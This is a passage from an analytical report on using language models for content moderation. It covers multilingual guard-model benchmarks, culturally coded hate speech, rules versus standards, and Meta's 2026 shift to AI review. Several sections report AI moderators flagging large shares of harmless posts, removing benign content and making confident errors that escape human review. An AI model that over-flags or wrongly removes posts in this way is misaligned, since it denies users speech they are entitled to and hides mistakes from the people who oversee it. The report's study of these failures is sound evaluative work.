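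An F1 of 83.9% is also slightly lower than a model would get by flagging every prompt in RTP-LX, which would be about 86%. *SingGuard* (2026) gives Llama Guard 3's precision on this test as 95%, its recall as 29% and its accuracy as 46%, which is possible only if about three quarters of the prompts are toxic. The newer models do catch far more toxic text than WildGuard, which must have missed roughly 70% or more of it in the 30 languages, but RTP-LX can't show whether they also avoid flagging harmless posts.

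Multilingual HateCheck is better suited to that question. In 2022, Röttger and others extended HateCheck to ten more languages. Native speakers wrote sentences for each skill tested instead of translating the English ones. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran five open systems on both suites. They measured how often each system flagged harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as counter-speech, and how often it missed implicit hate. For Qwen3Guard, they counted only "unsafe" as a flag.

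| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B: implicit hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

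Qwen3Guard has its lowest false-positive rate in Hindi, but this is because it flags few Hindi sentences of any kind, and it misses three quarters of the implicit hate in that language. PolyGuard flags more of the harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and it also misses more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi.

Moving Qwen3Guard to its strict setting would catch more hate, but when Sabadin and colleagues tried this on the smallest version of the model, it flagged 78–85% of the harmless sentences in ten of the eleven languages. The strict setting nearly closed the gap on RTP-LX, but this many false positives could make it unusable on a real service.

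The team also measured how reliably each model scored implicit hate above harmless sentences, which tests whether it can tell them apart regardless of where its threshold is set. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen3Guard's average over the nine other languages rose from 0.65 in its smallest version to 0.81 in its 8-billion-parameter version, but its result rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. Individual native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, so the sentences were clear enough. The more capable version had a wider gap between its best and worst languages on this test.

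Qwen3Guard did much worse in Arabic than in French or Spanish, even though Arabic made up more of its training examples (4.7%, compared with 3.0% for French and 2.7% for Spanish). A shortage of safety data therefore doesn't fully explain the Arabic result. The Qwen team produced much of its multilingual data by machine translation, so the model may have learned little from the Arabic examples about how Arabic speakers express contempt.

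The study's three researchers all have ties to Tuteliq, a company that sells detection of harmful behaviour, and their paper argues for that approach, although the models and sentences they used are public. They gave the guard models each sentence as if someone had typed it to a chatbot, and supplied no hate speech policy. A platform's own policy might improve the results. Neither this study nor *UbuntuGuard* tested the strongest general models of 2026, which may have closed more of the gap.

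Among the models tested, the gap between English and other languages has narrowed mainly for openly toxic text, and even that result depends on the test. On XSafety, another multilingual test set, Kumar and colleagues reported that PolyGuard had an F1 of 72% in English and 35% in the other languages.

### A correct translation and a wrong verdict

"Madoadoa" is Swahili for "spots". A researcher told Shahid and colleagues that people used the word to spread hatred and violence around Kenya's 2007–08 election. Suppose someone had posted, in Swahili, "It's time to clean the madoadoa out of our town." An accurate translation would be "It's time to clean the spots out of our town." An LLM moderator that receives the English sentence would probably take it as a call to help clean the town and approve it.

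The error here is cultural, not linguistic. The translator chose the right word and the moderator understood the sentence, but neither took account of what Kenyans meant by "spots" at that time. A model that judged the Swahili original would have a better chance of recognizing the meaning, since "madoadoa" may appear in its training data alongside reports of the violence, whereas the English word "spots" gives it almost no clue. But what a model learns from that data can go out of date. By the 2022 election, according to the same researcher, people spreading hate had switched to a phrase from a popular song.

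Tests made by translating English examples almost never reveal this kind of error. No English insult becomes "madoadoa" in translation, so a model could get every Swahili item right without knowing the word. The labels come from English too, which assumes that whatever is harmless or offensive in one culture is so in another. A Kenyan researcher pointed out that Americans casually call a friend "dawg", but that doing so in Kenya is disrespectful.

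Several of the main tests have this weakness. Kumar and colleagues built PolyGuard's test set by translating an English one with GPT-4o and copying the labels across. People checked 50 examples per language, drawn from the training and test data together. Their labels for the English and translated versions agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94. This is good evidence that the translations kept the original meaning, but the check can't reveal abuse that was missing from the English set. *UbuntuGuard* is a partial exception because its topics came from African experts. Google Translate produced the final wording, however, and in four of the ten languages, one native speaker per language checked 20 items.

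Other teams have started from local material. *BabelSafe* (2026) takes its policies from regional AI regulations in their original languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) introduces a guard model trained partly on culturally adapted examples in ten South Asian languages. It did better than CultureGuard, an earlier multilingual model.

*SEA-Guard* (2026) covers eight languages used in Southeast Asia. Its developers left out Khmer, Lao and hundreds of others because they had no benchmarks for those languages. The languages with the least data may therefore have no published error rate.

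A platform could also give the model local knowledge when it makes a decision. *Mod-Guide* (2026) describes a system that gives feedback on insensitive posts using passages retrieved from a collection supplied by Indigenous and religious minority communities. An entry on "madoadoa" could correct the error in the Kenyan example without retraining, as long as someone wrote it in time and the system searched for the Swahili word rather than its translation.

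### How moderation works in four languages

CDT studied content moderation in four languages before comparing them. Elswah's *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024) covered Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, and her *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (2024) covered Swahili in Kenya and Tanzania. The Tamil study (2025) covered India and Sri Lanka. CDT's *Moderating Quechua Content on Social Media* covered three major varieties of Quechua, a language family with 9 to 10 million speakers in the Andes.

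The researchers interviewed users, moderators and company staff, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users. Of the Tamil respondents, 58% said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted, compared with 42% for Quechua, 41% for Maghrebi Arabic and 22% for Swahili. These figures show that moderation affects many people in languages where its accuracy is poorly understood, but they are not error rates, since some of the posts may have broken the rules.

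Some of the failures come from how companies staff moderation. Contractors often assign a whole region to moderators from one country, so Tunisians review posts from the Gulf in a dialect they know less well, and Kenyans handle most Swahili posts from Tanzania. Moderators described two weeks of training and quotas of 700 to 1,000 items a day. The higher quota leaves less than half a minute per item in an eight-hour day.

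TikTok adapts more of its rules to local norms. For example, it allowed Kenyans to post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but prohibited Tanzanians from doing so, and moderators repeatedly forgot which rule applied in which country. Local rules can also restrict speech about women's rights or LGBTQ people when that speech conflicts with national norms.

Shahid and colleagues' interviewees put much of the blame on money. A former Meta employee said that its safety team prioritised the United States because most of the company's revenue came from Western markets. Platforms have also restricted access to their data, so local researchers can't easily collect the posts they need to build better tools. Several interviewees said that large companies were interested in local datasets and tools only if they were free.

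### What an LLM moderator should be compared with

An LLM moderator can be an improvement in many languages without matching a well-trained native speaker, because platforms never built a good classifier or hired enough reviewers for those languages. Platforms can use a general model in them immediately. Llama 3.3 scored 87.6% on ten African languages without training on policies and conversations in any of them. Platforms can also include the Kenyan or Tanzanian rule with each post, so moderation doesn't depend on recalling which one applies.

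Claims about coverage need more caution. Qwen3Guard accepts 119 languages, and Meta claims to cover the languages of 98% of people online, but neither figure measures how well a model judges content in those languages. Over 95% of Qwen3Guard's training examples were in 13 languages, and the model depends on its general training for the rest.

A fair evaluation compares language models with the system that actually makes moderation decisions in each language. The table draws on interviews by Elswah and colleagues, and practice varies between platforms.

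| Language | What the interviews describe | What a platform should compare an LLM moderator with |
|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | Contract moderators who often work across dialects, plus classifiers that do worse on Maghrebi dialects than on more widely used ones | The same mix of moderators and classifiers, with separate results for Moroccan, Algerian and Tunisian posts |
| Swahili | Mostly Kenyan contract moderators; on the Tanzanian forum JamiiForums, moderators who handle posts from their own country | Kenyan reviewers on large platforms, and local reviewers on JamiiForums |
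| Tamil | On some global platforms, reviewers who read English machine translations; on some Indian platforms, native speakers | Reviewers of translated posts in the first case, and native speakers in the second |
| Quechua | A few speakers covering very different varieties, translation into Spanish, and some use of language models already | Whichever of these the platform uses, including no review at all |

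Whether a model fixes context failures could depend on which reviewer it is compared with. The same model might judge a Tamil post better than a reviewer who reads a bad English translation, but worse than a Tamil speaker employed by an Indian platform.

Quechua is the hardest case to judge. Some users told Elswah and colleagues that they post in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often leave it unmoderated. An LLM moderator would probably catch some of the harassment that Quechua speakers now face. If it behaved as PolyGuard does in Arabic, it would also remove harmless posts that now stay up.

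## Whether these systems use judgment or apply more rules

If a policy's list of protected characteristics omits caste, a reviewer who considers the policy's purpose will probably remove caste-based abuse anyway, while one who only checks the list will leave it up. Much of the hope for LLM moderators is that they can follow a policy's purpose when its list is incomplete.

### Rules and standards

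Legal theorists distinguish between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, specifies in advance which facts settle a case. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, states a purpose or value and leaves whoever decides the case to apply it. Most real policies mix the two.

The neighbourhood forum could write its ban on insults either way:

- As a rule: "Remove any post that compares people of a nationality, ethnicity or religion to animals, unless the comparison is inside quotation marks."
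- As a standard: "Remove posts that make members unwelcome here because of their nationality, ethnicity or religion."

| Invented post | Under the rule | Under the standard |
|---|---|---|
| He said "Romanians are rats". Shame on him. | stays up | stays up |
| He said Romanians are rats. Shame on him. | removed | stays up |
| Count your spoons, Romanians are moving into number 12. | stays up | probably removed |

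The rule gets the second post wrong because the writer left out the quotation marks, and the third because that post mentions no animal. The forum could add text to fix both, but eventually somebody would post something the new text missed. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the open texture of language. In his example, a ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers roller skates, and no drafter can foresee everything people might bring. Lon Fuller replied that even a clear word can give the wrong result, since the ban would seem to cover a military truck mounted in the park as a war memorial.

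The standard can handle all three posts, but only if members trust the person who applies it. One moderator might take the remark about spoons as a joke, and another as an accusation of theft. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) draws on the legal theorist Frederick Schauer to explain that a standard leaves most of the important choices to the enforcer. The enforcer can then deal sensibly with unforeseen cases, but can also let dislike of the user affect the decision.

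Louis Kaplow argued that a rule takes more work to write and a standard takes more work to apply, so rules are worth writing when many similar cases arise, as they do on large platforms. Facebook's hate speech policy grew from about 50 words in 2011, when it asked users to show each other "mutual respect", to 1,600 words by the end of 2024, by Keydar and colleagues' count. Meta cut it to roughly 1,300 in 2025. An LLM moderator could change Kaplow's calculation, because applying a standard to each post might take it little more work than applying a rule.

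### The argument that a model can use judgment

The argument that these systems use judgment is that models understand ordinary language and a policy can state its purpose as well as its rules, so a model can apply the purpose where the wording fails.

Models understand most posts well enough, but hard cases often depend on exactly what a word covers. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested models on such questions from legal interpretation. Changing a question's format could completely change a model's conclusion, and the models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. Someone also has to decide what to ask the model. Pruss and Allen argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that judges who use a model to find a word's ordinary meaning still make discretionary choices.

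Policies can state a purpose, as Facebook's do in the "policy rationale" that opens each section, but most have several. The forum is meant to make everyone feel welcome and also to let people complain about their neighbours, and stating both aims doesn't settle which takes priority. Even a single agreed purpose can leave room for dispute, as when Meta and the Oversight Board disagreed about consent in the Himba photo. In a 2024 Lawfare article, the legal scholars Coan and Surden described a "law of conservation of judgment", according to which using a model moves human judgment elsewhere, such as into the wording of the prompt, but doesn't remove the need for it.

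The last step doesn't quite follow from the other two, because a model could understand the wording and the purpose and still give too much weight to one of them. Researchers have tested this directly, though with legal and everyday rules instead of moderation policies.

### The letter and the purpose

In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (2025, expanded 2026), Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan had people and models read short stories in which a rule's wording and purpose can conflict, then rate how far they agreed that the character broke the rule. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets disturbing customers. A well-behaved service dog violates the wording but not the purpose, and a squawking parrot violates the purpose but not the wording. Other stories involved vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and the shooting of wild animals.

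Both the wording and the purpose affected the ratings of all 13 models. To check that the models weren't repeating published answers, the researchers wrote new versions of the stories after four of the models had finished training. People unexpectedly gave the wording slightly less weight in the new versions, and all four models shifted the same way. In a later test with four newer, cheaper models, the models' average ratings for each type of case had a median correlation of 0.91 with people's, even though the researchers varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale.

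This is good evidence that models can take account of a purpose, but it doesn't show that they all give it the same weight. In a yes-or-no version of the test, two of the older models differed sharply on the cases that matter most. The ranges below cover two versions of the prompt.

| Model | Said the rule was broken: wording violated, purpose respected | Said the rule was broken: purpose violated, wording respected |
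|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 89–98% | 18–24% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 54–70% | 46–49% |

Claude 3 mostly followed a rule's wording, while Gemini came much closer to weighing wording and purpose equally. More reasoning had no detectable effect on most of the models that Nunes and colleagues tested in mid-2026, although Claude Sonnet 5 relied somewhat less on the wording when it reasoned for longer. They also asked whether a rule was broken, while a moderator has to decide whether to enforce it, and someone can agree that a service dog technically breaks a "no dogs" rule and still let it in.

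Experiments on AI judges suggest that language models follow the law more strictly than human judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, as with law students who had taken part in the same experiment. Professional judges were influenced by sympathy but not by precedent. Posner and Saran concluded that GPT-4o was "a formalist judge, not a human judge", after trying several prompts that failed to make it decide more like the professionals.

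The pattern also appeared in later experiments, according to UChicago Law's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. In one experiment, about which state's law should govern a dispute, GPT followed the applicable law consistently. Judges followed it more often when it was a fixed rule than when it was a flexible standard, though that gap could be due to chance.

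*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering about 50,000 decisions by laypeople, legal professionals and three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). People balanced the law against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for a litigant or to predict what a judge would do, but remained far more rigid than people.

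These results are compatible with those of Nunes and colleagues, because understanding a dog ban includes understanding its purpose, whereas sympathy for a defendant is a reason to depart from the law. The instructions also differed. Most moderation prompts tell the model to decide whether a post violates the policy, which is closer to "follow the law" than to "decide what is just". If moderation works the same way, an LLM moderator given Meta's published nudity rule would remove the photo of the Himba women, and one told only to be fair might stop applying the policy.

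Whether this rigidity is a fault depends on the platform. Norton and Rapoport (2025), in *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, cite Posner and Saran's view that a human judge's ability to depart from the rules can be a strength. But a company that wants thousands of reviewers to reach the same answer, as Facebook did, would welcome a moderator that ignores how likeable a user seems. The company would still need people to notice when a rule defeats its purpose.

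### Three descriptions of the same decision

Suppose an LLM moderator removes the post about the spoons under the forum's original three-line policy, which bans insults based on nationality. There are at least three ways to describe what happened:

- The model used judgment. It worked out what the ban is for and recognised that the post defeats it.
- The model applied a huge number of detailed rules, some from the policy and some from its training.
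- The policy didn't settle the case, so the model relied on preferences it had learned in training. An unwritten standard decided.

The best evidence for judgment is that models respond to a rule's purpose in stories they can't have memorised. Keydar and colleagues add a small test in which they gave Google's Gemini a one-line definition of hate speech and a sentence repeating the antisemitic claim that Jews own nearly all of America's major television channels. Gemini labelled the sentence as hate speech when it stood alone and when it began "According to Steve Bannon", but not when it began "According to NYT". The researchers interpret this as a systematic response to relevant context, similar to a judge's discretion.

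Three answers about one sentence can't establish that. The definition also mentions only attacks and incitement, with no exception for claims attributed to a newspaper. Gemini may have reasoned that a newspaper would be reporting the claim, while a political figure would be using it to provoke people. It may just as easily have learned to trust one name and distrust the other, in which case the result is evidence for an unwritten standard.

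### Rules by the millions

Keydar and colleagues describe these systems as "rules by the millions". They observe that Facebook's written policy became steadily more like a set of rules, but a language model doesn't apply it one condition at a time. It draws on an enormous number of patterns learned in training, each of which works like a tiny rule about words, speakers and situations. It weights these patterns differently and combines them into one verdict. The result looks like the flexible use of a standard, but nobody can read the patterns or find out which ones decided the case.

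One objection is that human judgment might work the same way, since a moderator who recognises a sneer is presumably using thousands of learned associations too. Keydar and colleagues accept this possibility and say their concern is the scale and opacity of the machine version. That concern is reasonable, but it makes "rules" a misleading word. The main advantage of a rule is that people can know it in advance and point to it afterwards, and they can't do either with a pattern inside a model. The description is therefore more relevant to accountability than to whether the model is using judgment.

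These systems also apply more rules in a literal sense. In OpenAI's GPT-4 workflow, resolving a disagreement usually adds text to the policy. Facebook's policy grew in much the same way, one difficult case at a time. A human reviewer can remember only so many rules, but a model receives the whole policy every time, so length might seem to matter less for a model.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that models often give inconsistent verdicts when they apply many rules at once. They gave six models 500 chatbot conversations and up to 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's guidelines for its own models. Each model judged every conversation against all the rules at once, then against each rule separately. A verdict was inconsistent if it differed from what the separate answers implied, for example if the model found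 no violation overall but found one when asked about a single rule. Inconsistent verdicts rose from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57.

In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when given all 57 rules.

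Part of the increase may come from false reports accumulating across questions. If a model wrongly reported a violation in 2% of single-rule questions, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly report at least one violation in 68% of conversations after 57 questions. But that can't explain why the models found fewer violations of the same rule when it appeared among other rules. This happened with most rules, and the verdicts almost always became more lenient. Requiring the models to go through the rules one by one made three of the six models more consistent and two less consistent. Training one model for consistency helped, as did rewriting the rules.

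The lenient verdicts aren't necessarily wrong, because lawyers also read a clause in light of the clauses around it, and there were no agreed correct answers to compare the verdicts with. Many of the largest changes involved style, such as being concise. A platform that adds a sentence to its policy to fix one case could unintentionally change how the model applies rules that were left unchanged. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) reports that Dave Willner listed complex rulesets among the unsolved problems of LLM moderation.

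### Preferences learned in training

Some earlier results support the idea that these models apply an unwritten standard. DynaGuard-8B still flagged most of what it had flagged before, even after researchers deleted the rules behind those flags. Giving models definitions of reclaimed slurs changed their rationales more consistently than their decisions. According to Bernard, Willner told a conference that the leading general models are more influenced by prior conceptions than his company's model, CoPE, is.

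The difference in how Claude 3 and Gemini weighed wording and purpose fits this too. The stories included no instructions on how much weight to give each, so the weighting must have come from the models. A platform that switched from one model to the other could change many borderline decisions without changing its policy.

Human moderators also bring preferences to the gaps in a policy, but a platform expects this and can ask two of them to compare their judgments. Coan and Surden (2025) warn that a model's legal analysis seems neutral and objective, and compare its appeal to the old hope of removing the judge's subjectivity from the law. One model's ratings also vary less than those of a group of people. In the study by Nunes and colleagues, people's ratings of the same case had an average standard deviation of 1.16 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.59 for Claude 3. If a model's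 preference is wrong, it will keep making the same mistake, with little disagreement to reveal it.

The three descriptions can all be partly true. A model built from millions of learned patterns might respond well to a stated purpose on one subject but not on another. A platform could test this by keeping the post and the rule fixed and changing only the stated purpose. For example, it could tell the model that the forum bans insults to make members feel welcome, and then that it bans them only to prevent violence. If the model uses judgment, its verdict on the spoons should depend on the purpose. If the verdict stays the same, it probably comes from the model's own preferences.

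### Deciding by precedent

Courts in common-law countries deal with gaps another way, by following earlier decisions. In *VLM as Policy*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to KuaiMod, a moderation system they built for the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou. They compare ordinary moderation, in which reviewers apply a code, to civil law, and argue that a code can't be updated fast enough to keep up with trends on the platform. KuaiMod learns from decided cases instead.

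The team collected videos that many users had reported, disliked or criticised, along with popular ones that hardly anyone objected to. Human annotators decided which videos broke the platform's policies and how. A large model that handles images and text then wrote an explanation for each label. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters learned to follow the same steps: describe the video, look for violations, check users' comments if the answer is still unclear, and give a verdict with reasons. To keep it current, the team trains it daily on a few hundred cases where its verdict conflicted with users' reactions. If reviewers conclude that the users were wrong, the new example includes an explanation of why the video might upset people but is still allowed.

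On a test of 1,000 Kuaishou videos, 422 of which broke the rules, KuaiMod compared well with the alternatives.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| KuaiMod | 92.4% |
| Intern-VL, trained on the same cases without written reasoning | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o, not trained on the cases | 76.2% |
| KuaiMod's base model before training | 52.7% |

KuaiMod wrongly flagged about 2% of the permitted videos and missed 15% of the violations, but the test left out most of the difficult cases. The permitted videos came from a high-quality queue of videos that users had not reported and almost nobody had disliked, and the team kept only videos on which its annotators agreed. The test therefore gives little evidence of how KuaiMod handles videos that are unpopular but allowed.

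In live trials of KuaiMod on two of Kuaishou's services, user reports fell by 24% and 19%. KuaiMod reviewed videos that users had already reported more than five times, and the platform stopped promoting the ones it judged to be violations. Reports would have fallen even if many of those judgments were wrong, because fewer people saw the videos that attract reports. Time spent on the services hardly changed, so the restrictions didn't drive viewers away, but Lu and colleagues don't report how many creators lost their audience by mistake.

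Precedent is useful in court partly because a judge names the earlier case and the losing side can argue that the new one is different. KuaiMod can't cite the cases behind a decision because its past cases have become part of its weights. In that respect it is closer to a classifier that the company retrains every day and that writes out its reasoning. *Case as Judge*, which compares each post with stored cases, could in principle show users the cases that counted against them.

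A platform could instead put precedents in the prompt, but the evidence on that is mixed. Katz and Zamir found that precedents had little effect on their models' decisions, while Posner and Saran found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o. The two experiments may have used precedent differently, since in Posner and Saran's war crimes case it was the law the court was supposed to apply. When models were given past moderation decisions, some improved and others flagged too much.

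### Legitimacy and accuracy

All of these tests compare a model's answer with one that somebody has marked as correct. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that matching such an answer is the wrong goal because hard cases have no agreed answer. He points out that 26 of the 43 free speech cases the US Supreme Court decided over 20 years produced dissents. Platforms also have no democratic mandate for their power over what people can say, so they need users to accept that power as legitimate.

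He would therefore judge easy cases, which are the great majority, by whether decisions are accurate, quick and transparent, and hard cases by whether decisions are well reasoned and users can take part in the process. He thinks language models are less suited to deciding hard cases than to separating them from easy ones, explaining decisions, finding context for human reviewers and helping users take part. He also thinks overall accuracy can hide unfairness, because a system that is right 99.99% of the time would still be worrying if its errors fell mostly on one minority.

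His argument works best for contested cases, such as the "two buttons" meme. It doesn't help much with the breast-cancer photos, where hardly anyone would defend the removals. Users have little reason to accept a system that keeps making mistakes like that, even if it explains them politely. Accuracy also matters in separating hard cases from easy ones, because a user whose hard case is treated as easy won't get the better process.

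Some evidence suggests that outcomes matter more to users than procedure. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them: paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. Users saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with the decision made more difference than who had made it. Users can agree with a wrong decision, so their agreement doesn't measure accuracy. The study also measured only how legitimate a process seemed, while Huang is partly concerned with whether a platform's power is justified.

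Explanations written by a model raise a further problem for his proposal, because they may not describe what caused the decision. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) makes a related objection to using language models in court, arguing that fluent text is not enough to make an interpretation legitimate. In the "two buttons" case, a language model could have written a persuasive explanation citing either of the two rules Facebook relied on, and the user could not have known which one decided the case.

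## Live use, human review and appeals

Running a language model on every post would be slow and expensive for a large platform, and few platforms would trust one with every decision. Platforms therefore place the model between cheaper tools and human reviewers, and its position affects which of its mistakes people notice.

### How a post moves through the system

If the neighbourhood forum grew to millions of members, a post there might pass through four stages:

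1. Cheap filters check every post. Some compare images with digital fingerprints of known illegal material, and small classifiers score the text. Most posts go no further.
2. The LLM moderator judges the posts that the filters pick out and those that members report.
3. People review the posts the model is unsure about, along with grave cases such as threats of violence, whatever the model's score.
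4. The author can appeal against a removal, and a member can challenge a decision to leave a reported post up.

According to Neumann and colleagues, trained classifiers are the first line of moderation on almost all large platforms, while people mostly handle edge cases and appeals and label training data.

Platforms can also use language models to decide which posts people don't need to review. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* quotes a 2025 statement in which Meta said it was using language models to take posts out of review queues when "highly confident" that they broke no rule. But if someone reports the stalker's "Nice to see you again today", a model without access to the earlier messages could rate it harmless with high confidence, and the report would never reach a person.

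### Why confident errors never reach a reviewer

Suppose the forum removes every post that the model scores above 0.9, leaves up every post below 0.1, and sends the rest to a reviewer.

| Model's score (invented example) | Posts | Wrong verdicts | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1, left up | 8,000 | 80 | Nobody, unless a member complains |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 1,000 | 300 | A reviewer |
| Above 0.9, removed | 1,000 | 50 | Nobody, unless the author appeals |

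It makes sense for reviewers to check the middle band, because the model is wrong 30% of the time there and much less often elsewhere. But even if reviewers never made a mistake, 130 errors would remain outside that band (50 wrong removals and 80 missed violations). Counting how often reviewers overrule the model would tell the forum nothing about those errors. If one in five affected authors appeals, 10 of the wrong removals would come to light. The missed violations are harder to find, since their authors have no reason to complain.

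A model that lacks context can easily be confident and wrong. If it receives only "It's time to clean the spots out of our town", it has no sign that anything is missing. Confidence scores can also be badly calibrated, as Laya's were on Reddit comments.

A platform can raise the score needed for automatic removal. Meta did this in early 2025, and in some cases also required several layers of review before removing content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, these and other steps halved its mistakes in the United States. But a higher threshold doesn't help when a harmless post gets a very high score, such as 0.99.

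To find those errors, the forum would have to take a random sample of the confident decisions and have people label the posts without seeing the model's verdicts. A sample of 200 removals would contain about 10 of the 50 errors. If 1% of the removed posts were in African American English, the sample would include about two of them, so the forum would need a separate, larger sample to check those posts.

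### Meta's move to language models

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI for enforcing its rules "over the next few years", once the systems consistently did better than its existing methods. It would also rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools were built on large language models.

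Meta said that in early tests the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta claimed coverage of the languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before.

Most of these examples involve scams, impersonation and solicitation. The people responsible try to avoid detection, but there is usually little dispute that they are breaking the rules. Good results on these cases don't show how well the systems handle satire or reclaimed slurs.

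The Oversight Board's co-chairs replied within days in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations for users, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

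The change went faster than the March announcement had suggested. In May, Meta cut 8,000 jobs, some of them in teams that deal with abuse, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. In June, the *Financial Times* reported that language models had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies the 90% target to all content review, which would be a much bigger change.

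The *Financial Times* also reported that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year, although Meta disputed that cost was the reason. One insider said the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid rollout.

According to The Decoder, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had recently told staff to switch to Meta's own model, Muse Spark. The switch could change borderline decisions even though Meta's written rules stayed the same. The models also learn from past decisions by human reviewers and may have picked up their mistakes.

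On October 1, the Oversight Board opened its research on LLM moderation. It has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, and it asked the public for advice on when posts should go to a person, how appeals should work and how to audit the models.

CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, warned in response that some hate gets through. One of its examples is an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "6 million" next to a juice-box emoji. The emoji stands for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. If Meta made its models more tolerant of dark humour, they might miss more posts like this.

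In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that they also described "skeleton teams" and said users find it harder than before to get a mistake corrected. These employees have seen the system from the inside, but their accounts don't include error rates.

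bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That is a large increase, but some of it may come from better recording. The counts also don't show how many takedowns were mistakes or whether a language model was involved.

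Meta rejected the criticism. It said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. It also said that users could appeal.

### What the 13% figure can hide

The Decoder had already attributed the November figures of 13% and 10% to Meta in June. Both are much smaller than the result for sexual solicitation. Meta may have measured that result differently, but if mistakes fell by over 60% in that area and by 13% on average, the gains in other areas must have been much smaller, and the models could be worse than people in some of them.

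The following example is invented. Human reviewers and a model each judge the same 100,000 posts, 2,000 of which are in a minority dialect.

| Invented example | Posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority dialect | 98,000 | 4,900 (5.0%) | 4,150 (4.2%) |
| Minority dialect | 2,000 | 100 (5.0%) | 200 (10.0%) |
| All posts | 100,000 | 5,000 (5.0%) | 4,350 (4.4%) |

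Total mistakes fall by 13%, while mistakes on the minority dialect double. The total would be the same if mistakes on the minority dialect had halved to 50 and those on the majority dialect had fallen to 4,300. Nothing published shows that Meta's models treat any group this way. But the employees complained about particular languages, and an overall average can't show how the models perform on each one.

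Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in one quarter of 2025. That percentage was bound to be small because most of the items were never likely to be removed. On 200 billion items, 0.1% would still be 200 million wrong removals. Precision is more useful here because it counts only the posts Meta acted on. Social Media Today reports that Meta put its precision at 90%, which means that about one action in ten was a mistake.

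Even these measurements depend on who labels the posts. In late 2025, Meta's estimate of how often people see nudity or sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work. It now plans to use AI to help produce such estimates. If the model that moderates posts and the model that measures violations both miss the same coded insult, the insult will stay up and Meta's figures won't count it as a violation.

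To settle the dispute with its employees, Meta would have to publish:

- wrong removals and missed violations as separate rates for each policy, with the number of posts tested
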